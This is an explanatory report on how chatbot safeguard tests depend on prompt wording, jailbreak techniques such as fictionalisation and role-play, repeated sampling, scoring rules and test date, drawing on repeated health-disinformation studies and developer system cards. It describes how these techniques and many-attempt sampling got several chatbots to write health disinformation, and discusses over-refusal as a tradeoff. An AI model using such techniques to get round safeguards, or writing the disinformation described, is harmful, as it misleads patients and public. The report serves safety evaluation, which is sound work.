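# How far tests of chatbot safeguards depend on wording, jailbreak techniques and the date of testing

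## What is a safeguard test, and what can change its result?

A safeguard test checks whether a chatbot will give harmful help to someone who asks for it. The tester writes a list of harmful requests, sends them to the chatbot and counts how many it refuses. Academic researchers, AI companies, journalists and governments all run such tests, and the public usually sees the result as a single percentage. That percentage depends partly on the chatbot, but also on how the tester phrased the requests, whether they came with a trick for getting past the chatbot's defences, how many times each was sent, who or what scored the replies, and when the test took place. Two competent teams can therefore report quite different but correct figures for what looks like the same product.

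In this report, a safeguard is anything meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful help. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a slightly narrower definition in its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which limits the term to technical measures that developers of the most advanced models adopt to keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions.

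### Where the safeguards sit

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a product built around a large language model, a system trained to take in text and produce a reply. Some safeguards are part of the model itself. After the model has learned from a very large body of text, its developer trains it further to respond in ways people prefer, which includes declining certain requests. This safeguard is present wherever the model is used.

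Other safeguards are part of the product around the model. An input filter screens the user's message before the model receives it, and an output filter screens the reply before the user sees it. These filters may themselves be AI models. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it surrounded the model with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect likely misuse and keep the main model from responding. Anthropic tuned them cautiously and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

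The product's operator can also give the model instructions, called a system prompt, that come before every conversation and that the user does not normally see. The operator can change them quickly because this takes no retraining. Shortly before launching Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that the model tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping. The company partly fixed the problem by adding a passage to the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, that steered the model away from describing self-harm as effective. Three months earlier, Anthropic had dealt with weaknesses in Claude Fable 5 in much the same way, and left fixing the model itself to the training of later releases.

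Testing the product is therefore different from testing the model. Software developers can send text from their own programs to a model through an API, without going through the consumer product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports results for both routes, on harmful requests in seven languages and 16 areas of company policy. Through the API, with no system prompt, 94.67% of responses were harmless, compared with 99.53% on claude.ai. Harmful responses were thus about eleven times as common through the API (5.33% compared with 0.47%). The company had switched off its production filters in both cases, so the system prompt accounts for most or all of the gap. In longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations on the API and 94% on claude.ai.

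The ranking of models can even reverse between the API and the app. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, scored 96.34% on the API and 98.54% on claude.ai. Testers would conclude that Opus 5 is the safer of the two models if they used the API, and the less safe if they used the app.

Filters can also change which model answers a prompt. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, when a prompt triggered Fable 5's classifiers in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The API refused flagged prompts unless the tester had enabled a fallback. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, only a separate log entry recorded the switch, so a tester who didn't check the logs could mistake another model's answers for Fable 5's.

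An outside tester can sometimes work out whether a safeguard belongs to the model or to the product built on it by keeping one the same and changing the other. In September 2023, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues asked for health disinformation through two products that both ran OpenAI's GPT-4 (*Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, 2024). ChatGPT wrote it but Microsoft's Copilot refused, which points to something Microsoft had added. Anthropic's Claude 2 refused both on claude.ai and on Poe, a site that offers several companies' models, while Meta's Llama 2 complied on Poe. This points to a safeguard in Claude 2 itself.

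Some companies now deliberately offer the same model with different layers of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. A single refusal rate for "the model" therefore means little. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major deployment configuration rather than once per model. SecureBio, which assesses models before release, asks for a version as close as possible to the one the public will get, and another without safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do if someone got round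 them.

### The steps of a test

The tester starts with a prompt set, a fixed list of requests. A direct prompt makes a harmful request with no attempt to get round the safeguard. A jailbreak technique is a known way of presenting the request so that the safeguard fails to stop it. Menz and colleagues used two common ones, which they call fictionalisation (the user says the content is for fiction) and characterisation (the user gives the chatbot a role to play).

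A safeguard test's result depends partly on whether the requests it lists as harmful really are. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 "harmful" prompts from a large published comparison of jailbreak techniques and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Answering such questions is not a safeguard failure, but each answer raised the chatbot's failure rate.

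Next, the tester sends each prompt a set number of times. Sending it once is common, but repeating it is better because chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Anthropic, for instance, ran 61 harmful coding requests ten times each on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model it released in October 2026.

Then a judge scores the responses. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another AI model. A response counts as a refusal if it declines the whole request or the part that matters, and as unsafe compliance if it gives the harmful help requested. Many responses fall in between. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injecting a drug but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively to see a wider range of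 possible failures, and it marked many such responses as harmful because of their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. The same responses would have scored better under a more lenient rule.

Finally the tester combines the scores into one number, most often the attack success rate: the share of harmful requests that end in unsafe compliance, under a stated rule for counting attempts. For a test with one attempt per prompt the formula is

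attack success rate = (1/n) × [J(R₁, P₁) + J(R₂, P₂) + … + J(Rₙ, Pₙ)]

where n is the number of prompts, Pᵢ is a prompt, Rᵢ is the response to it, and J is the judge's verdict, 1 for unsafe compliance and 0 for anything else. If each prompt goes in K times, the tester has to choose. One option is to average over all the responses. Another is to give a prompt a 1 if any of its K responses earned a 1, which yields the at-least-once rate, and this can only stay level or climb as K grows. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" invites confusion here, since what it normally counts is goals achieved and not attacks that worked.

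A chatbot that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Good tests therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, by including such requests on sensitive subjects. Anthropic's election test pairs 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all the harmful requests and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones. Reducing harmful responses can increase over-refusal. The claude.ai system prompt that sharply cut Fable 5.1's harmful responses also raised its over-refusal rate from zero to 0.34%, which most people would consider a small drawback by comparison.

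### Thirty prompts, six results

Suppose a tester has 30 direct prompts. In March she sends each one to a chatbot once, and a trained person scores the replies against a written rule. She then repeats the test five times, each time changing one thing from the original test.

| What she changes | Requests counted as unsafe compliance | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the March test) | 3 of 30 | 10% |
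| Wording: the same requests in other plain words | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| Technique: fictionalisation before every request | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| Attempts: five per prompt, any success counts | 8 of 30 | 27% |
| Judge: a word-matching rule scores the March replies | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| Date: the March test again in June | 1 of 30 | 3% |

The reworded prompts are still direct prompts, because they ask for the same things just as openly. Neither 10% nor 20% is the more correct figure, since each list is only a sample of the ways people might ask. Fictionalisation instead tests how well the safeguard holds up against a user who is trying to get past it.

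Testing each prompt several times, as in the row for attempts, requires choosing how to combine the results. Five attempts at 30 prompts give 150 responses. Suppose 15 of them are unsafe, spread over eight prompts, two of which fail at least three times out of five. Three different rates would accurately summarise these results. The average over all responses is 10%, the same as in March. The share of prompts that fail at least once is 27%, and the share that fail in most attempts is 7%.

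The change of judge involved no new messages to the chatbot. The word-matching rule looks for stock phrases of apology and counts every reply without one as compliance. It misses one harmful reply that opened with an apology and wrongly flags four polite refusals that contained no such phrase, so the count of compliant replies rises from three to six.

The June figure is the hardest to interpret. The March test is a single-time test, run once within one short period, and the June run is a retest. Successes may have fallen from three to one because the company improved a filter or edited the system prompt, but the fall may also be due to chance. If every prompt had an unchanging one-in-ten chance of success, a run of 30 would produce one success or none about 18% of the time. Every test has a noise floor, the amount by which its result varies when nobody has changed anything on purpose. Only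 a change too large for chance and scoring to explain counts as drift.

A company could truthfully advertise the 3% and a newspaper could truthfully print the 40%, but the difference between them wouldn't show that the chatbot had got better or worse. The two numbers measure different things, so no statistical test can make the comparison valid. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for patients on the new drug and three-year survival for those on the old one.

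### Three claims a test may support

The most modest claim a safeguard test can support is that a failure is possible. One unsafe response proves this, provided the judge read it correctly, however many attempts the tester needed. Much red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is done only to show this. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism, because a tester who only wants examples of failure isn't estimating a failure rate.

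A claim about how often safeguards fail should include the test conditions. In one test, an automated attacker tried to subvert Fable 5.1 while the model was operating a computer. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic reports as 0.07%. The two successes came in different scenarios, so an attacker allowed 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in 2 of the 14, or 14%. The 0.07% figure is relevant to the risk from a single stray attack, while 14% is more useful for someone facing a persistent attacker. Anthropic recorded five successes against Opus 5 but drew no conclusion from the difference between the models, because it could not distinguish that difference from noise at such low rates.

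Readers most often take away a third claim, that the safeguard is reliable and will keep working. This claim covers requests that nobody sent, techniques that nobody tried or has yet invented, and versions of the product that did not yet exist, so no finite number of refusals can prove it. Copilot refused all 120 prompts that Menz and colleagues sent in September 2023, two thirds of which used jailbreak techniques, but by December it was writing the same disinformation in response to direct prompts. Claude 2 refused on both dates, but Menz and colleagues still acknowledged that other wordings or techniques might have succeeded.

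Developers do not make the full claim either. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would work for a wide range of forbidden requests, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of work. UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief period of testing. Anthropic considers it "likely impossible" to prevent such jailbreaks completely. Its stated aim is to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

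## What happened when the same health-disinformation test was repeated?

Researchers based mainly in Adelaide have run much the same test of chatbot safeguards three times, in September 2023, December 2023 and November 2025. Menz and colleagues reported the first two rounds, and several of them ran the third. Only Claude refused every request in all three. Copilot refused everything in the first round but complied with direct prompts 12 weeks later, while ChatGPT became stricter. The 2023 models are long obsolete, so the early figures are now useful mainly as a baseline.

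### September 2023

Health disinformation means false health claims spread on purpose. Menz and colleagues chose two such claims for the first round: that sunscreen causes skin cancer, and that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Both circulate widely online, and a person who believed them might give up sun protection or chemotherapy. The researchers asked each chatbot for a scientific-looking blog post with testimonials and journal references that the chatbot could make up if necessary. They wrote four versions of each request, aimed at young adults, parents, older people and people with a recent cancer diagnosis, and sent each version five times. Each chatbot therefore received 40 direct prompts, but only eight different texts.

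The five products were ChatGPT and Copilot, both running OpenAI's GPT-4; Google's Bard, running PaLM 2; Claude 2 on Poe; and Llama 2 on HuggingChat, a free site for trying openly available models. The researchers left every product on its default settings.

ChatGPT wrote all 40 posts, Bard 37 and Llama 2 36, which makes 113 posts from 120 requests. Bard took 23 minutes to produce its 37. The seven refusals offered little protection, because a user could send the request again. Copilot and Claude 2 each refused all 40 direct prompts, so the researchers tried jailbreak techniques on them. They sent each product 40 prompts with fictionalisation and 40 with characterisation, in which the chatbot was to play a doctor convinced that the claim was true. Both refused all 80. Claude 2 sometimes added that it could not take on fictional roles, and Menz and colleagues took this as a sign of a further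 safeguard, separate from its recognition of the topic.

Trying jailbreak techniques only on products that refuse direct prompts saves effort, and it is enough to show whether a product can be made to write disinformation at all. But it means we don't know how often ChatGPT, Bard or Llama 2 would have complied with the jailbreak prompts in September 2023, so later jailbreak results for their successors can't be compared with results from that month.

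### The retest 12 weeks later

Between the two rounds, Menz and colleagues told the developers which prompts they had used and what the chatbots had written. Anthropic and Poe confirmed they had received the report. The developers of the three products that had written disinformation did not, even after a reminder a week later.

In the December retest, the researchers used only the prompt version aimed at young adults and sent it five times for each claim, so each product received ten direct prompts instead of 40. Between the two tests, Google had replaced PaLM 2 with Gemini Pro as the model in Bard.

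| Product | Direct prompts, September | Jailbreak prompts, September | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 40 of 40 complied | Not tried | Complied only with a jailbreak technique |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 80 | Complied with direct prompts |
| Bard (PaLM 2, then Gemini Pro) | 37 of 40 | Not tried | Complied with direct prompts |
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 36 of 40 | Not tried | Complied with direct prompts |
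| Poe (Claude 2) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 80 | Refused, even with jailbreak techniques |

The December column has no counts because the article lists which products wrote disinformation on each topic, but not how many of the five attempts succeeded. The article also reports that the three permissive products refused 7 of 150 prompts across both rounds, which is hard to reconcile with that list. All seven refusals and 120 of the prompts were in September, which leaves 30 prompts and no refusals for December. Yet ChatGPT must have refused direct prompts in December, or it would not have needed a jailbreak technique. Perhaps the 30 include ChatGPT's successful jailbreak attempts in place of the direct prompts it refused. In its press release, BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, repeated the figure of 7 of 150 and said that safeguards had not improved, which overlooks the change in ChatGPT.

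Chance is a poor explanation for Copilot's reversal, even with so few attempts. Suppose that Copilot had the same fixed probability p of complying with each direct prompt in both months. The probability that it would refuse all 40 in September and then comply at least once in five attempts on each of the two claims in December is

(1 − p)⁴⁰ × [1 − (1 − p)⁵]²

The December result is unlikely if p is small, and the September result is unlikely if p is large. The expression is greatest when p is about 4%, and even then it is less than 1%. This calculation assumes that the attempts were independent, but it also leaves out the 80 jailbreak prompts that Copilot refused in September, which make chance an even less plausible explanation. Copilot's behaviour therefore almost certainly changed between September and December.

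Menz and colleagues concluded that a recent update had removed or compromised the safeguards, but they could not tell whether Microsoft had intended this. The product was changing in several ways at the time. Microsoft's *Celebrating the first year of Copilot with significant new innovations* (2023), dated 5 December, reports that the company had brought Bing Chat and its other assistants together under the Copilot name about two weeks earlier, with a new website. Microsoft was also testing a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, with selected users and planned to introduce it widely in the following weeks. OpenAI had changed ChatGPT as well. On 8 December, its Twitter account, ChatGPTapp (2023), replied to complaints that GPT-4 had become lazier. It said the model had last been updated on 11 November, between the two rounds of testing. "GPT-4" may therefore have meant a different model in December than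 in September. No public evidence links any of these changes to the new results.

The December round also covered three new claims: that vaccines cause autism, that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine cures covid-19, and that genetically modified foods are part of a secret government plan to reduce the world's population. In February 2024 the researchers added a sixth, that sugar causes cancer. Copilot wrote disinformation on all six when asked directly, and Claude 2 refused all six. The other products' responses varied by topic. ChatGPT wrote disinformation on modified foods and sugar when asked directly, but needed a jailbreak technique for vaccines and hydroxychloroquine. Bard wrote disinformation on modified foods but refused on vaccines, hydroxychloroquine and sugar, even with jailbreak techniques. Llama 2 wrote disinformation on modified foods and sugar when asked directly, needed a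 jailbreak technique for hydroxychloroquine, and refused every prompt on vaccines.

Bard and HuggingChat would have passed a test that asked only about vaccines and failed one that asked only about modified foods, so a difference between topics can easily be mistaken for a change over time. Menz and colleagues mention earlier research in which Copilot and Bard both refused to write disinformation about vaccines and electronic cigarettes, and they contrast it with what the two products wrote by the end of their own study. The contrast is fair for Copilot, which was writing vaccine disinformation by December, but Bard was still refusing to write it.

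### Was the model refusing, or the product?

Menz and colleagues ran the same model on two sites, and used the results to attribute Copilot's September refusals to the product and Claude 2's to the model. Claude 2's refusals on both Poe and claude.ai would not have been enough on their own, because each site might have had its own filter. But Llama 2 wrote the posts on Poe, so Poe was not blocking health disinformation from every model.

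The method works only if both sites run the same model, which is uncertain in both cases. Copilot users could choose between Creative, Precise and Balanced modes. The Decoder's *Bing Chat offers 100% GPT-4 in creative and precision modes* quotes Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of search, as writing that Balanced used a combination of models that included GPT-4. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023), he also described Balanced as the default. The researchers used default settings, so they may have been comparing GPT-4 on ChatGPT with a mixture of models on Copilot. If so, the refusals still came from Microsoft's product, but not necessarily from a filter placed around GPT-4.

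The researchers may have compared Claude 2 on Poe with Claude 2.1 on claude.ai. The swap took place in the December round, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) had announced on 21 November that the new model was already running claude.ai for free and paying users. This doubt matters less, because Llama 2's compliance on Poe is enough to rule out a site-wide filter. Poe may still have had a setting that applied only to Claude, though nothing suggests it did.

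By December the GPT-4 comparison had reversed. ChatGPT now refused direct prompts on sunscreen and the alkaline diet, while Copilot complied. Someone who ran the comparison only in September would have credited Microsoft with the extra safeguard, but someone who ran it only in December would have credited OpenAI.

Menz and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only the consumer products, not the models on their own, and that the companies had published too little for them to work out which safeguards were operating. They also warned that results might vary with the wording and over time.

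### November 2025: 90 prompts on six platforms

The third round took place almost two years later, on 27–30 November 2025. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) took its prompts from the 2023 study and covered all six of that study's topics. The researchers tested the successors of the five original products and added Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Each platform received 30 direct prompts, 30 with characterisation and 30 with fictionalisation, whether or not it had refused the direct ones. Every prompt went into a new conversation so that earlier exchanges could not affect the reply. Two reviewers scored the responses independently and agreed on all of them.

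The table shows how many of the responses they counted as disinformation.

| Platform and model | Direct (of 30) | Characterisation (of 30) | Fictionalisation (of 30) | All prompts (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 | 58 (64%) |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 | 60 (67%) |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 | 54 (60%) |
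| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 | 66 (73%) |

On direct prompts, Gemini was as safe as ChatGPT and Claude, but it complied with 58 of the 60 jailbreak prompts, more than any other platform. Modi and colleagues suggest that its safeguard reacted mainly to how a request was phrased, not to what it asked for. The results fit that explanation, though a test from outside cannot show how the safeguard works. Testing only direct prompts can mislead. It would have put Gemini level with the two safest platforms, but across all 90 prompts Gemini did slightly worse than Grok, which had the poorest record on direct prompts.

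A jailbreak technique does not always make a chatbot more compliant. Grok wrote disinformation for 19 of the direct prompts but for only 10 of those with characterisation. The researchers do not explain the drop. Playing a doctor may have led Grok to treat the claim more critically, or the role may have made the request look more suspicious, but the counts are not enough to choose between these explanations. Fictionalisation raised Grok's total to 25.

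All the prompts were English text, and the researchers did not repeat the test after the four days. Modi and colleagues submitted the article less than three weeks later, but it was published on 20 April 2026, nearly five months after the test. The first study's results, from September 2023, were six months old when *The BMJ* published them in March 2024. By then Copilot's perfect score had been out of date for at least three months.

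### How well do the three rounds compare?

Modi and colleagues compare their results for direct prompts with those from 2023 and find that Claude stayed the same, ChatGPT and Gemini appeared to improve, and Copilot got worse. The Llama models produced disinformation in both rounds. Some of these findings are more reliable than others, because the topics, sites and scoring rule changed between rounds as well as the models.

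The September 2023 counts cover only sunscreen and the alkaline diet. The 2025 counts pool six topics, so if the 30 direct prompts were spread evenly, 20 were about topics not tested in September 2023. Two of the sites also changed. The researchers reached Claude through Poe in 2023 and through claude.ai in 2025, which probably matters little, since Claude had refused on both sites in 2023. Llama moved from HuggingChat to Meta AI, Meta's assistant, so any difference between the two Llama results could come from the newer model or from whatever Meta had built around it.

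The change in scoring matters most for ChatGPT. In September 2023, it added disclaimers to 37 of its 40 posts, saying that the content was fictional or that readers should check it with a doctor. Menz and colleagues still counted these posts as disinformation, noting that the disclaimers came after the references, where anyone could easily delete them. In 2025, Modi and colleagues did not count a response as disinformation if it clearly warned that the content was inaccurate. If all 37 disclaimers had met that standard, ChatGPT's score for September 2023 would have been 3 of 40 instead of 40 of 40, and most of its apparent improvement would come from the new rule. Some probably would not have met it, since advice to consult a doctor is not an admission that a claim is false. The September 2023 score under the 2025 rule is therefore between 8% and 100%.

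Either scoring rule can be defended. Someone who plans to spread the post will delete the disclaimer and still have usable disinformation, but a reader who sees the whole reply has at least been warned. A comparison across years needs the same rule for both tests, though, and the researchers could apply one by rescoring the posts from 2023.

The jailbreak prompts provide better evidence that ChatGPT improved. In December 2023 it still wrote posts about sunscreen and the alkaline diet when the researchers used a jailbreak technique. In November 2025 it wrote no disinformation in response to any of 60 such prompts. This comparison is not conclusive, because the article does not report how many of the December posts carried disclaimers. Menz and colleagues also published their prompts in a supplement in March 2024, so any company could since have trained its model to refuse those particular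 requests. The November result is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than the same result on new prompts would be.

Google's chatbot really did improve on direct prompts, and disclaimers cannot explain the change. Bard attached them to only three of its 37 posts in September 2023, so it would have failed on at least 34 of 40 under the 2025 rule, whereas Gemini failed on none of the direct prompts. But on half of the topics, it seems to have become worse at resisting jailbreak techniques. In the winter of 2023–24, it refused to write about vaccines, hydroxychloroquine or sugar even when the researchers used these techniques. In 2025 it complied with all 30 characterisation prompts, across all six topics. The researchers had made only a handful of attempts per topic in the earlier test, too few to rule out occasional failures, but a product that now fails every time has very probably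 changed. Modi and colleagues do not discuss this decline, because they compare the years on direct prompts only.

Copilot's decline since September 2023 is also real. The new scoring rule cannot have produced it, because the 2025 rule is more lenient and the older one would have counted at least as many failures. Copilot's failures with jailbreak techniques rose too, from none of 80 prompts in September 2023 to 46 of 60 in November 2025. Research from outside the Adelaide group has also found Copilot's safeguards weak. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, a version running GPT-4o refused medical disinformation in only 15 of 50 cases.

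The comparison misdates Copilot's decline. Copilot had already failed by December 2023, while it was still running a version of GPT-4. Modi and colleagues describe it as going from refusing all direct prompts in 2023 to complying with almost half in 2025, which suggests a gradual weakening or a fault in the newer model. The article's introduction also lists Copilot among the products that often produced disinformation in the 2023 study, which contradicts the article's results section.

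With a later starting point, the trend may even run the other way. By February 2024, Copilot had written disinformation on all six topics in response to direct prompts. In November 2025, it did not do so for 16 of 30 direct prompts on the same topics. This is an improvement if Copilot complied nearly every time in the earlier tests, but a decline if it complied only once or twice per topic. The 2024 article does not report how often it complied, so the direction of the change is unclear.

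## How much does the result vary when the identical prompt is sent again?

In September 2023, Menz and colleagues sent each direct prompt to Google's Bard five times, and Bard refused only three times in total. It must therefore have refused at least one prompt on one attempt and written the requested disinformation on another. Bard wrote all its posts within 23 minutes, so a change to the product is unlikely to explain the difference.

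### Why the reply changes

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and then draws a token at random, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading tokens. If token i has score sᵢ and the temperature is T, then

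probability of token i = exp(sᵢ/T) / [exp(s₁/T) + exp(s₂/T) + …]

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 95% chance of opening its reply with a refusal and a 5% chance of opening with an answer, a ratio of 19 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the ratio, making it 361 to 1, and cuts the chance of an answer to about 0.3%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the ratio to its square root, about 4.4 to 1, and increases the chance of an answer to 19%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score. The developer of a consumer chatbot normally chooses the temperature, and users cannot see or change it.

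The opening of a reply matters because models tend to refuse in stock phrases. In a test in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 91 harmful prompts at temperature 0 and began 87 of the refusals with "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of its replies to prompts it had refused at temperature 0 diverged from the original opening within four tokens. About half of these replies refused in other words. The rest no longer matched any known refusal opening, though they did not necessarily give harmful help.

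Temperature 0 should remove the variation, but some remains. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order can differ between identical requests. A server processes many people's requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Other people's requests can therefore change the token scores slightly, which is enough to change which token the model picks if the top two are nearly tied.

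Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used software whose arithmetic did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same, but the server was slower.

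Some APIs let testers set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the sampling but not the rounding. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of requests to OpenAI's API with fixed seeds still produced occasional differences in the replies. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding has a significant effect on tokens whose probability is between about 0.2 and 0.8, but little effect on those close to 0 or 1. Rounding should therefore rarely change the reply to a request that the model is almost certain to refuse, but should change the reply to a borderline request more often.

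### How often refusals flip

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often these effects change a refusal into something else. The study first appeared in December 2025, and Larsen revised its figures in October 2026. Larsen sent 876 direct prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four fairly small, openly available models. Each model received each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, producing 70,080 replies. An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

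The table shows the share of prompts whose five replies at a given temperature did not all get the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Larsen also calculated a stability index, the share of a prompt's replies that fall into its most common category. The average index fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. Both averages are close to 1 because most prompts score exactly 1 at either temperature. At temperature 1, 19.4% of prompts had mixed labels, and the overall average implies that these prompts averaged about 0.70, or three to four matching replies out of five.

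Many of these flips were between refusal and partial compliance, so not all of them are safeguard failures. Across all 20 replies, an average of 24.9% of prompts had mixed labels, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. Requests about copyrighted material were by far the least stable. Fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agreed for 89% of these requests, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. A set of clearly dangerous requests would probably produce steadier results.

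The judge also caused some of the flips. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 had mixed labels on 81 prompts, and for nine of these all five replies were identical, so only the judge's label had changed. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of prompts, so its wording varied far more often than whether it refused.

Larsen compared single replies from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict on the same prompt. They agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 90.3% at temperature 1, and 92.5% when Larsen pooled all four temperatures. Taking the majority of three replies raised agreement at temperature 1 to 94.8%. Larsen recommends at least three replies per prompt as a general minimum, but says one is enough at temperature 0 and advises three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

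A majority verdict is a poor standard for a safety test, however, because it can hide harmful replies. If a chatbot gives harmful help in four replies out of 20, the majority verdict is still refusal, and a tester who sends the prompt once and sees a refusal will appear to be right. Three attempts are usually enough to show what a chatbot normally does, but they often miss what it does occasionally. If a prompt gets harmful help 5% of the time, three attempts will all end in refusal 86% of the time.

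How much this variation matters depends on whether the tester wants to measure the overall share of unsafe replies or find the prompts that can produce them. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sent 5,694 prompts to two small models five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe replies was 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the second, but the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 771 to 1,554. For Google's Gemma 3n, the share stayed at 0.63%, while the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 84 to 290.

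A few attempts per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the overall failure rate well, but not to reliably identify which requests could get through. Some of the extra failures are probably scoring mistakes, since the AI judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200 replies.

### The at-least-once rate

The gap between these two measures follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a prompt has a probability p of getting harmful help on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that one attempt fails to get it is 1 − p, and the chance that K attempts in a row all fail is (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

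1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If attempts are independent, a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts and a 98% chance in 392, even though the safeguard is equally strong throughout.

For a whole prompt set, the at-least-once rate also depends on how the failures are distributed across prompts. One chatbot might always comply with 20 of 100 prompts and always refuse the other 80, while another complies with each of the 100 prompts one time in five. Both have an attack success rate of 20% when the tester sends each prompt once. After 49 attempts per prompt, the at-least-once rate is still 20% for the first chatbot but almost 100% for the second.

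Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they raised the temperature of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023. The success rate for single attempts stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts kept rising. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

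Other experiments also suggest that temperature affects consistency more than it affects the average. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that the failure rates of GPT-4o and two smaller models changed little between temperatures 0 and 0.8. The failure rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% to 3%, but Broadwater counted gibberish as failure, and it accounted for most of that model's failures at temperature 0.

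Published comparisons sometimes set one technique's rate of succeeding at least once in many attempts beside another's single-attempt rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues that reported success rates of 0.89 for its own jailbreak technique and 0.31 for an established rival on the same Llama 2 model. The new technique varied the model's sampling settings and left the prompts unchanged. It took eight replies to each prompt under each of 49 combinations of settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising reply for the judge. The rival, which uses an automated search to find text to add to a prompt, got a single reply per prompt.

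A prompt with a 1% chance of success would almost certainly have counted as a success for the first technique and a failure for the second. The new technique may still be better, but the two figures are not enough to establish that. The second technique's search had produced a sequence of 500 candidate additions for each prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest it would have been fairer to try 392 of them and count the prompt as a success if any worked.

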